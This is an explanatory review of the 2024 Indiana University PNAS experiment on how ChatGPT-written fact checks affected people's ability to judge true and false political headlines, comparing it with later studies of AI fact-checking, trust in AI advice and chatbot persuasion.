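# The 2024 Indiana University study of ChatGPT fact checks and people's ability to judge headlines

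## What did the Indiana researchers test, and how?

Journalists have mostly checked facts by hand, but since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 people have also tried using large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to questions. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in PNAS in December 2024, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested how fact checks written by ChatGPT affect people's judgment of political headlines. They showed participants the headlines together with the fact checks, which on average did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT was running on a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that is no longer available, so the findings about the model are dated, though those about how people respond to AI fact checks may still hold.

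The four authors, Matthew DeVerna, Harry Yaojun Yan, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, belonged to Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, a research centre that studies how true and false information spreads online. Early tests of ChatGPT as a fact-checker looked promising, and the group wanted to know how readers would use its output before anyone built it into a social media platform.

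### The appeal of automated fact checks

Human fact checks work, at least when people see them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Warning labels from professional fact-checkers cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Belief still fell by 12.9% among the participants who most distrusted fact-checkers.

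Professional fact-checkers cannot keep up with the number of claims. A professional may need several hours or even days to check one claim, according to Quelle and Bovet (2024) in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*. Local news organisations in the United States produced 976 fact checks between January 2022 and that year's Election Day, while thousands more claims went unchecked, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (2023). Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects, down from 464 in 2024. An LLM writes a fact check in seconds, at very little cost.

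### Measuring discernment

The study's main measure is discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones has a discernment of 35 points. The same calculation works for the headlines a person would share.

A study of fact checks has to measure belief in both true and false headlines, because a fact check can make people doubt everything. Suppose the person in the example grows more suspicious and now believes 40% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones. In a study that looked only at false headlines, this would look like a success, a drop of 15 points, even though discernment has fallen from 35 to 30. Too much doubt is also the more common error. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled the results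 of 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They found that people were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, and concluded that there is more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news.

### Participants, headlines and conditions

DeVerna and colleagues recruited 2,159 people in the United States through the survey company Qualtrics, which filled quotas for gender, age, race, education and party so that the sample would resemble the population. About 51% were Democrats and about 44% were Republicans, counting people who leaned toward either party.

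Every participant saw the same 40 real headlines in random order, laid out like Facebook posts, with a picture and, where the story had one, an opening sentence. Twenty were true and twenty false, and each group had ten headlines that favoured Democrats and ten that favoured Republicans. The researchers chose them from a pool of 317 political stories, using a pretest to balance the set for qualities such as familiarity and sensationalism.

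About half the participants, the belief group, answered yes or no to whether the claim in each headline was true. The others, the sharing group, answered whether they would consider sharing the story online. The researchers asked each group only one of these questions because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of the conditions running at the time.

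| Condition | What participants saw with each headline | People in belief group | People in sharing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No fact check | 241 | 267 |
| Forced | ChatGPT's fact check | 247 | 269 |
| Optional | An offer of ChatGPT's fact check, which they could decline | 261 | 263 |
| Human fact check | A fact check written by a person | 300 | 311 |

Participants in the forced and optional conditions knew that the text came from ChatGPT. Those in the human fact check condition learned only that they would see fact-checking information. The researchers ran the first three conditions in March 2023 and added the fourth a year later, when the journal's reviewers asked for it. They preregistered the first three, publicly filing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

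### One question per headline

On 25 January 2023 the researchers put each headline to ChatGPT once, through its public website. The prompt was always "I saw something today that claimed", followed by the headline and then "Do you think that this is likely to be true?", which was meant to resemble what an ordinary user might type. They left out the publisher's name, which participants could see in the post and which is strong evidence that a headline is false when the publisher is a satire site. ChatGPT also had no search results or other documents to read before answering.

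ChatGPT's answers were about a paragraph long and seldom gave a plain yes or no. Three of the researchers therefore independently labelled each answer true, false or unsure, and the majority label became the verdict. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. They scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally want, which indicates good agreement with some borderline cases.

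ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and 2 unsure. It labeled 3 of the 20 true headlines true, 13 unsure and 4 false, for an accuracy of 15%. The paper's abstract reports 90% accuracy on false headlines, which makes the model look slightly better than it was, because a program that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100%.

### The breaking news problem

The headlines, which the researchers printed in a supplement with ChatGPT's answers, explain much of the gap. Most of the false ones came from satire and hoax sites such as the Halfway Post and World News Daily Report. In one, Trump was suing his grandchildren for breaking non-disclosure agreements they had signed as infants. In another, the Supreme Court had granted a man 40 acres and a mule. People can doubt these headlines without following the news. In 15 of the 18 answers where ChatGPT judged a headline false,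 it began by calling the claim unlikely or highly unlikely, and in many it went on to explain that the act would be illegal or odd for a president.

The true headlines were ordinary political news from between 16 August and 3 September 2022, such as a judge ordering Senator Lindsey Graham to testify, a prison sentence for a retired police officer, and a round of student debt relief. GPT-3.5 had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so its main training text contained nothing later. Ten of the 13 unsure answers begin with "It is possible". The three correct answers concern headlines vague enough to answer from older knowledge. For example, when asked whether there is such a thing as a Joe Biden superfan, ChatGPT replied that some people are fans of Biden.

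DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem" because developing stories often concern events that were not in the model's training data. They acknowledge that 40 headlines are too few to establish why ChatGPT did better on the false ones. Their supplement gives some reason for caution about explaining the difference by the headlines' age. It shows that at least four of the false headlines appeared after September 2021, including reports of Hillary Clinton's death and Anthony Fauci's arrest, and ChatGPT judged all four correctly. The absurdity of the false headlines probably helped it at least as much as their age did.

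Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on large sets of fact-checked claims, including 3,000 statements from the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and found no sudden fall in accuracy for claims made after the models' training cutoff. They suggest that later rounds of training on human feedback may have extended what the models knew. The kind of claim may also matter, since older knowledge often helps somewhat in checking a politician's statement about taxes or crime but helps very little in checking whether a judge issued a ruling last week.

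It could be hard to tell whether ChatGPT was judging a headline false or simply lacked recent information. On 2 September 2022 the Washington Times correctly reported that Trump had pledged to pardon some of the defendants in the January 6 Capitol riot, as he had told a radio host. ChatGPT answered that, as of its knowledge cutoff in 2021, Trump had made no recent public statement about such pardons. It also commented on the president's pardon power and advised checking credible sources. This answer didn't deny that Trump made the pledge in 2022, but the coders labelled it as judging the headline false, and a hurried reader might well have taken it that way. The coders labelled a rather similar answer about student debt "unsure". In that answer, ChatGPT said it was "not aware of any recent announcements" but allowed that the claim could be right.

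Trump's revived claims that Biden has dementia are the subject of another of the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false, and the answer opens in almost the same words as the answer on pardons. Most of the answer about a New Yorker article on "Trump-Prosecution Syndrome" is an objection that the phrase is not in common use. Only the fourth answer is plainly wrong. In it, ChatGPT called it highly unlikely that a company would ask its shareholders to delay a merger with Trump's media firm, and added that Trump was not involved in any media company. These labels matter because the study's clearest harmful effect on belief comes from these four headlines.

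The same reliance on information from 2021 led ChatGPT to the right answer on the hoax about Hillary Clinton. It replied that Clinton had been alive and well at the cutoff and that the report was therefore likely to be false.

### Would another prompt have done better?

In 2024 the researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the headlines again, this time through OpenAI's programming interface, to see how much its answers depended on the prompt's wording. They repeated the original question, then asked for only "true" or "false", then asked for "true" or "false" with reasons.

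| Prompt | 20 true headlines: true / unsure / false | 20 false headlines: true / unsure / false | Accuracy, leaving out unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, website, 2023 | 3 / 13 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 18 | 84% |
| Original question, programming interface, 2024 | 1 / 19 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 8 | 100% |
| True or false only, 2024 | 7 / 0 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 18 | 63% |
| True or false with reasons, 2024 | 8 / 0 / 12 | 2 / 0 / 18 | 65% |

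When asked the original question, the model now gave an unsure verdict on 31 of the 40 headlines, twice as many as the year before, though its nine firm verdicts were all correct. Forcing it to choose removed the unsure verdicts and left its accuracy at 63% to 65%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The percentages in the last column have different denominators, so the raw counts are easier to compare. With a forced choice, the model was right about 25 or 26 headlines and wrong about 14 or 15, compared with 21 right and 4 wrong in the original run. Most of the forced-choice errors were true stories that it called false.

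DeVerna and colleagues conclude that better prompts may not easily remove the risk. That seems fair for a model without access to the news, since rewording a prompt can't supply information about events missing from its training text. They think retrieval from trusted sources is more promising.

### Who remained in the sample

The 40 headlines included a made-up one saying that the sky is yellow. The researchers told participants about it beforehand, instructed them to answer "yes" to it, and excluded anyone who answered "no". Between 50% and 67% of people failed this check in the seven groups with a recorded rate. The researchers have no rate for the forced condition of the sharing group because of a data collection error.

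This strict filter also excluded people who read every headline carefully but forgot the instruction and answered honestly about the sky. The remaining 2,159 resemble the American population on the quotas, but they are probably better than most people at reading and following instructions. Someone scrolling through a feed may pay much less attention to a paragraph from ChatGPT, which would make its effects, good or bad, smaller. In the sharing group, 50% of people failed in the control condition and 60% in the human fact check condition. The researchers think this difference may come from changes in how Qualtrics recruited people between 2023 and 2024.

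Other limits come from the materials. DeVerna pointed out in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that participants saw a single response from one outdated version of ChatGPT, and that a more interactive setting might give different results. The sharing group reported what they would consider sharing, which earlier research has found to correlate with what people actually share, though the two are not the same. Sorting the 40 headlines by verdict also leaves very few in some groups. The findings about false headlines with an unsure verdict are based on two items from satire sites, one about a group called Blacks 4 Trump and the other about a Trump voter who wanted Taco Bell shut down.

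## Did ChatGPT's fact checks help people tell true headlines from false ones?

On average, the fact checks did not help. Participants who saw ChatGPT's fact check under every headline (the forced condition) did slightly worse than participants who saw none (the control condition), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues compared the forced and optional conditions with the control condition, as they had preregistered, in *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking* (2023), a preprint of the PNAS paper.

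| Group | Condition | Change in discernment, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Forced | −4.50 | −10.04 to 0.90 |
| Belief | Optional | −0.27 | −5.52 to 5.03 |
| Sharing | Forced | −0.43 | −3.93 to 3.05 |
| Sharing | Optional | −0.67 | −4.18 to 2.92 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Discernment in the control condition was about 39 points for belief and 8.5 points for sharing, so even the largest change would only lower belief discernment to about 35.

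A 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For belief in the forced condition, it runs from a loss of ten points to a gain of less than one. The data fit a sizeable loss or no effect but hardly fit a useful gain, so it is safer to conclude that the fact checks didn't help than that they did no harm. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the true change was about eight points or more.

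This interval reflects differences between participants but not between headlines, and a different set of 40 headlines might have given a different result. A regression in the paper's supplement accounts for both kinds of difference and adjusts for age and education. It gives the same loss of 4.5 points with a standard error of 3.6, or an interval from about −11.6 to 2.6.

Sharing discernment barely changed because willingness to share rose by nearly the same amount for true and false headlines. In the same kind of regression, the forced condition raised willingness to share by 4.9 points for false headlines and 4.5 points for true ones. This rise, too, could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

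### Effects by verdict

The average combines headlines that ChatGPT judged correctly with ones it misjudged or was unsure about. DeVerna and colleagues therefore sorted the headlines by verdict and compared the forced and control conditions within each category. This analysis was exploratory, and they had filed no predictions for it.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT judged false fell by 12.75 points (interval −18.67 to −6.89). This is the study's clearest sign of harm. Participants took these verdicts seriously even though the survey warned them that ChatGPT might not always be accurate.

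Belief in false headlines with an unsure verdict rose by 9.12 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.77, though the sharing result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). Both figures come from two headlines. ChatGPT began its answer about the Trump voter and Taco Bell by saying it was possible that someone with racist views might want the chain closed, which may have made the story sound more plausible. ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 true headlines, and belief in those rose by only about one point, which suggests that unsure verdicts don't generally make people more credulous. DeVerna and colleagues also note that in earlier research, readers tended to take an uncertain fact check as a sign that a claim was false.

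The one clear benefit was in sharing. Willingness to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT judged true rose by 11.09 points.

The words "can decrease" in the PNAS title are based on these exploratory results. The average decrease is not significant, and the abstract states only that the fact checks did not significantly improve discernment. The early preprint's title covered both findings by describing AI as "ineffective and potentially harmful". The title of a later version, *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model can decrease news discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), omitted "ineffective". The published title is accurate if "can" means "for some headlines", but a reader could easily think it describes the average effect. PsyPost reported that participants who saw ChatGPT's fact checks "showed reduced discernment compared to the control group", then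 gave the figures for individual verdicts as examples.

### Where the average loss comes from

The paper's supplement gives the estimated change in belief for each category of headline. Greater belief in true headlines raises discernment, and greater belief in false ones lowers it. The paper does not combine these estimates, but doing so shows how much each category contributes to the average loss of discernment.

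| Headlines | Number | Change in belief, in points | Contribution to discernment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, judged false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True, judged unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, judged true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| False, judged false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, judged unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |

For the 20 true headlines, the average change in belief is (4 × −12.0 + 13 × 1.2 + 3 × 4.8) / 20 = −0.9. For the 20 false headlines, it is (18 × 2.9 + 2 × 9.8) / 20 = +3.6. The difference, −0.9 − 3.6 = −4.5, matches the average effect on discernment.

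About half the loss comes from the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT judged correctly. People who read that these headlines were unlikely to be true believed them slightly more often than people who saw no fact check. If this effect is real, a more accurate model would not remove all the harm, because some of it comes from how people respond to correct fact checks.

The evidence for the effect is weak, however. It is significant in the regression comparison (P = 0.014) but not in the analysis of the raw data, so DeVerna and colleagues kept it out of the main text. Another table in the supplement lists the same 2.9-point rise with a standard error of 3.0 instead of 1.0, which makes it far from significant (P = 0.337). The larger standard error accounts for the similarity among one person's 40 answers and among different people's answers to the same headline. The smaller one appears to treat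 all 19,520 answers as independent, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The same problem affects the other regression comparisons by verdict, although the drop in belief for true headlines judged false is large enough to remain significant after the correction.

The loss can also be divided up another way. Belief rose in four of the five categories, so people in the forced condition may have been slightly readier to answer "yes" to any headline, whether by chance or because there was more text to read. Such a tendency raises belief in true and false headlines alike, so it cancels out when discernment is calculated. If it accounts for 2.9 points in every category, the correctly judged false headlines contribute nothing to the loss, and the fall in belief in the four true headlines judged false grows to 14.9 points. Those four headlines would then account for 3.0 of the 4.5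 points lost, or about two thirds.

The experiment can't show which account is right. ChatGPT's errors could explain most of the average loss, though possibly not all of it.

### The comparison with human fact checks

Human fact checks did much better, raising belief discernment by 18.06 points and sharing discernment by 8.98 points compared with the control condition. Both gains were significant. PsyPost wrongly described the 18.06-point gain in discernment as an increase in belief in true headlines.

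The two numbers are close because nearly all the gain came from true headlines. In the regression, human fact checks raised belief in true headlines by about 17 points and lowered belief in false ones by only 1.1 points, a drop that could easily be chance (P = 0.705). For false headlines, the human fact checks flatly stated that the claim was false, usually noting that it came from a satire site, but they did little more to reduce belief than ChatGPT's long answers.

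Part of the reason may be that true headlines left more room for improvement. Pfänder and Altay found that people doubt true news more than they believe false news, and that this tendency is stronger when headlines come with a picture and an opening sentence, as many did here. Even so, in Martel and Rand's pooled experiments, warning labels clearly reduced belief in false headlines, so this set of mostly satirical stories may be unusual.

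The advantage of the human fact checks therefore lies in the true headlines, where the two kinds of fact check differed in much more than who wrote them. The human fact checks correctly confirmed all 20 true headlines, while ChatGPT confirmed only three. The human ones opened with a plain verdict, such as "The above claim is True", followed by an assurance that the publisher was reliable. The one about student debt, for example, described CNN as "a reputable and trustworthy news organization". ChatGPT was not given the publishers' names and usually ended by advising people to check credible sources.

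The human fact checks for false headlines came from another study, which had none for true headlines, so one of the researchers wrote those after reading each article. The researcher already knew that the stories were true, whereas a working fact-checker would have to find out. The fact check about Google Play barring Trump's Truth Social app reaches the right verdict but wrongly dates the decision to August 2020, two years before the article appeared.

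These differences make the human fact checks a useful benchmark for what accurate, clearly worded information can do, but they don't show that people respond better to human writing than to AI writing. Testing that would have required ChatGPT fact checks that were equally accurate and clear. ChatGPT did confirm three true headlines, and belief in them rose by 4.8 points, much less than with human fact checks. But those headlines are a poor substitute for such a test because they were already the most believed in the control condition.

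Another weakness is that the human fact check condition ran a year after the control condition, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two. By then, some participants may have learned that Trump had promised pardons or that a judge had ordered Lindsey Graham to testify, which would have raised their discernment even without a fact check.

DeVerna and colleagues reply that they followed the same protocol both times, matched the samples on the same quotas, and found the same result in regressions that account for age and education. But the two groups may still have differed in ways the regressions do not account for, such as political knowledge or attention to the task. A new control group in 2024 would have answered much of this objection.

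Such differences would have to be large to explain the whole gain, which is more than five times its standard error. Belief in false headlines was also almost the same in the two groups, which is evidence against a general change in how readily people answered "yes". Accurate human fact checks probably helped, but the study's estimate of how much is less certain.

### When participants could choose

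When fact checks were optional, people who opened one were much more likely to believe false headlines than people who declined. For false headlines that ChatGPT correctly judged false, the gap was 29.35 points, with an interval from 20.81 to 37.93.

This could be because the people who chose to read the fact checks were already more likely to believe the headlines, not because the fact checks persuaded them. The instructions told participants they could ask ChatGPT for help "if you are unsure", so someone who recognised a false headline as a joke had no reason to ask and would answer "no". Suppose half of the people who asked would have believed the headline without the fact check, and reading it lowered that share to 40%. They would still believe the headline more often than those who dismissed it at once, even though the fact check had helped them.

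Uncertainty alone does not explain every result. It should also make people who open fact checks less likely to believe true headlines, since those who are sure a headline is true have no need to check. Among people who opened fact checks, belief in true headlines was 16.59 points lower when ChatGPT judged the headline false, though the wrong verdict may also have misled them. But belief was 5.51 points higher when the verdict was "unsure" and 7.46 points higher when it was "true". Perhaps some participants were both more interested in the fact checks and more inclined to answer "yes". This would fit the results in the sharing group, where people who opened fact checks were between 29 and 39 points more willing to share headlines in every category.

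The averages for the whole optional condition also suggest that most of these gaps come from who chose to open the fact checks. People opened a quarter of the fact checks, so if opening one raised willingness to share false headlines by 38 points, average willingness would be about nine points higher than in the control condition. In the regression, it was 0.8 points lower. Similarly, a 29-point effect on belief would raise average belief in false headlines by about seven points, but it rose by only 0.5.

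DeVerna and colleagues also describe the pattern as strong selection bias. They suggest that participants may have made up their minds before opening a fact check, then disregarded the answer. Participants may have opened it perhaps to confirm their opinion or to see whether the AI was wrong. DeVerna told PsyPost that the results offer some evidence that people ignored accurate fact checks they had chosen to view. That is possible, but the researchers did not record what participants believed before they looked, so they can't tell who ignored a fact check and who was partly persuaded by it. The randomised comparison shows only that offering the fact checks did not measurably change average discernment.

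### Attitudes to AI and party loyalty

Before seeing the headlines, participants rated their agreement with four statements about AI, such as "I trust artificial intelligence", on a seven-point scale. Their attitudes did not significantly change the fact checks' effect on average discernment. Among those in the sharing group who chose to open fact checks, willingness to share both true and false headlines was about four points higher for each additional point of favourable attitude towards AI. Because these participants chose to open the fact checks, this result has the same selection problem as the others from the optional condition.

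People in the control condition were about seven points less likely to believe headlines that favoured the other party, but party loyalty did not significantly change the effect of ChatGPT's fact checks on discernment. Among ten comparisons that separated headlines by ChatGPT's verdict, the one exception was in the sharing group, for true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about. In the control condition, people were about 10 points less willing to share these headlines when they favoured the other party, while in the forced condition they were 3 points less willing.

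## Do people respond to AI fact checks in the same way in later experiments?

AI fact checks helped people in most later experiments, but the AI was usually more accurate than the ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues tested, and it often presented its answers differently. Three explanations could account for the 2024 result. ChatGPT may have been wrong or unsure too often to be useful. Readers may have been unable to find a verdict in answers that began with phrases such as "It is possible". Or people may be bad at telling when AI advice is right, so they reject some good advice and accept some bad advice.

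All three explanations may be partly true, but they predict different results. If accuracy was the problem, a more accurate model would solve it. If hedging was the problem, the same model would have helped more by answering plainly. If people misjudge which advice to trust, they will miss some of the benefit of even a good model and still be misled by its remaining errors.

### How people use AI advice

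The broadest evidence on trust comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting who would be rearrested. One dataset was the belief data from the 2024 headline experiment. Across all ten, the AI was right 77% of the time.

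People mostly kept their own answers when the AI disagreed with them. They switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately, so that no one has to judge the AI's advice. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer.

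The figures for a typical 100 cases show why this can work better. The AI is right and the person is wrong in about 21 of them, and the reverse is true in about 13. Someone who receives AI advice corrects about 7 of the 21 errors and makes about 3 new ones. The second person sides with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it is right, which corrects 15 errors, and in 53% of those where it is wrong, which adds 7. The net gain is therefore about 8 correct answers, compared with about 4 from AI advice. Berger and colleagues put the method's average advantage over AI advice at 4.45 percentage points (interval 3.73 to 5.27). They calculated this by pairing existing answers from people who had judged alone, so nobody has yet shown the same gain in live use. The method also needs a second person for a fifth to a half of cases.

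For the headline dataset, the advantage was 3.0 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.9, so there may have been no advantage. Berger and colleagues counted ChatGPT's unsure verdicts as errors, which put its accuracy at 52%, or 21 of the 40 headlines. In a yes-or-no analysis, this turns "unsure" about a true headline into "false". A participant who read "It is possible" and then believed the headline is therefore counted as having rejected bad advice, even though ChatGPT hadn't called the headline false.

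The 2024 experiment also recorded only one answer per person for each headline, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people took the advice by comparing the control and forced conditions. The better evidence for the trust explanation comes from the six datasets in which the same people judged cases with and without advice, but none of them is about news headlines.

### A newer model with web search

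No one appears to have directly replicated the 2024 experiment with a newer model. A replication would need new headlines, because recent models' training text probably covers the events of 2022.

The closest experiments are by He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each one with a chatbot, and rate it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web, and had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. It had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. The 412 people in the first experiment used both, while the 293 in the second chose one. Depending on the version and the experiment, the chatbot correctly judged 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

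| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, judged true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, judged unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True, judged false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, judged false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, judged unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False, judged true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, the chatbot's wrong verdicts changed people's judgments about as much as its right ones. People were somewhat less swayed when it called a false headline true. The fact checks helped overall because the chatbot was usually right, which supports the accuracy explanation. But people's limited ability to spot its errors also supports the trust explanation.

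These figures allow a rough test of whether accuracy alone can explain the 2024 result. If people had responded in the same way to ChatGPT's 2023 verdicts, the first experiment's figures would give an average change in trust of (3 × 0.93 − 13 × 0.63 − 4 × 0.96) / 20 = −0.46 for the 20 true headlines and (18 × −0.78 + 2 × −0.49) / 20 = −0.75 for the 20 false ones. The second experiment's figures would give +0.08 and −0.83. In both cases false headlines would lose trust relative to true ones, so discernment would have improved even with ChatGPT's poor accuracy.

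The accuracy of ChatGPT's fact checks can explain why the 2024 participants didn't get better at judging true headlines, but not why 18 correct verdicts failed to lower their belief in false ones. The reason might be ChatGPT's hedged wording, or it might be the satirical headlines, since even blunt human fact checks hardly reduced belief in those.

The comparison is only rough because trust is not the same as belief, and He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because being asked again suggested that they should. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received AI replies moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer, but the control group also moved 0.10. The benefit is probably real, though. In a preregistered experiment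 with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that LLM fact checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons their result differs from the 2024 one. Their chatbot had web search and instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could ask questions instead of reading a fixed answer. The compulsory verdict was another difference. Because all of these changed at once, their experiments can't show how much each one mattered.

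### Does hedging make a fact check less useful?

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people. Participants judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, read an AI answer, and judged again. The answers included either a little or a lot of supporting detail and were worded with low, medium or high confidence. Participants also had to say which side the AI had taken.

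Detailed answers worded with medium confidence changed people's beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also changed beliefs but persuaded fewer people to switch sides.

Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misread it. This was more likely when the AI sounded unsure. That fits the hedging explanation well, since even the researchers who coded ChatGPT's answers in 2023 did not always agree on the verdict.

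The way an AI expresses uncertainty also seems to affect how people respond. In a study by He and colleagues, a chatbot lowered trust in false headlines when it called them "unverifiable", which sounds like a warning. ChatGPT's "It is possible", which can sound like mild support, was followed by greater belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about. But hedging can also help when the AI is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers.

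An AI verdict without reasons may not be enough to help people judge headlines. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared 278 people who saw political headlines alone with 244 who also saw short AI labels, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". The labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation. This average combines favourable and unfavourable labels, whose effects could partly cancel out, so it is weak evidence of how well people told true headlines from false ones.

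### Conversations and lasting skill

The best-known result that seems to contradict the 2024 study comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot then answered their particular reasons. The experiment included 2,190 believers (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*), and belief fell by 22% (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*). The reduction lasted, but in follow-up work belief did not fall when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving evidence.

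The two results are compatible. Costello and colleagues told the chatbot which way to persuade people, whereas ChatGPT had to determine whether each headline was true. Models also have much more writing to learn from about well-known conspiracy theories than about recent news. The same persuasive ability can do harm when the chatbot argues for something false. Costello and others found in 2026 that LLMs were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it", according to He and colleagues.

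The two papers by Rani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe separate experiments with very similar chatbots, based on GPT-4o with web search. In the 2025 paper, 80 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after three rounds of conversation with the chatbot, but was about 60% again when they judged new items without help.

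In the 2026 paper, 67 people completed three sessions over four weeks, discussing each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, compared with 34% in Berger and colleagues' datasets. But before the experiment, Rani and colleagues removed the six items that the chatbot misclassified, leaving 49 that it got right. Participants therefore had good reason to follow it, and the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed its mistakes.

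Participants in Rani and colleagues' experiment did not become better at judging news on their own. By week 4, their accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in week 0, mainly because they missed more fabricated stories. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, and the interval ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers think the larger drop may come partly from short-term dependence or tiredness. The experiment had no group that completed the same sessions without AI, so it's hard to say that the chatbot harmed people's skills, but there is no sign that it improved them.

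### Does it matter who the fact check comes from?

The 2024 participants knew that the fact checks came from ChatGPT, which might have made them dismiss its answers. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied trust in human and AI fact-checkers among 291 American adults. Trust depended on two common ideas about machines: that they are more objective and precise than people, and that they lack human judgment. Participants understood a fact-checker's method better when it used evidence than when it relied on typical features of fake news, but they also thought more about the lack of human judgment. Because the experiment was about trust, it doesn't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

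Attributing a fact-check label to AI can be an advantage with some audiences. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans an imitation Facebook feed in September 2025, with 12 posts endorsing false statements by Donald Trump and five endorsing true ones. Some posts carried a label attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI. Among the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post, the engagement rate for false posts without a label was 57.5%. AI labels reduced this by 2.3 percentage points and labels from other users by 2.1. Labels from fact-checkers reduced it by one point, which was not statistically significant.

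In Hegemann (2025), *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, the gap in engagement between true and false posts grew from 1.5 to 4.4 points across all labels combined. This is a small gain in discernment, and Hegemann does not report it separately for AI labels. Engagement also included comments, which may have been critical of the post. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users.

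That advantage could disappear if people come to see AI as partisan. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. People who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued more with the chatbot, and their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect.

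Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact checks they knew came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They found no such split for Perplexity, an AI search service. In He and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the chatbot's political leaning made little difference. The main exception was that people gained less trust in true headlines that went against their politics when the chatbot's leaning did too.

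### Why some experiments find a benefit

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | What people saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | 52%, with unsure counted as wrong | One paragraph, often hedged | No gain in discernment |
| He and colleagues | 80% to 91% | A clear verdict and a conversation | Trust followed the verdict, right or wrong |
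| Rani and colleagues, 2026 | Right on all selected items | A conversation | 21 points more accurate with AI, no lasting skill |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Instructed to argue for economists' consensus | A conversation | Less belief in misconceptions |

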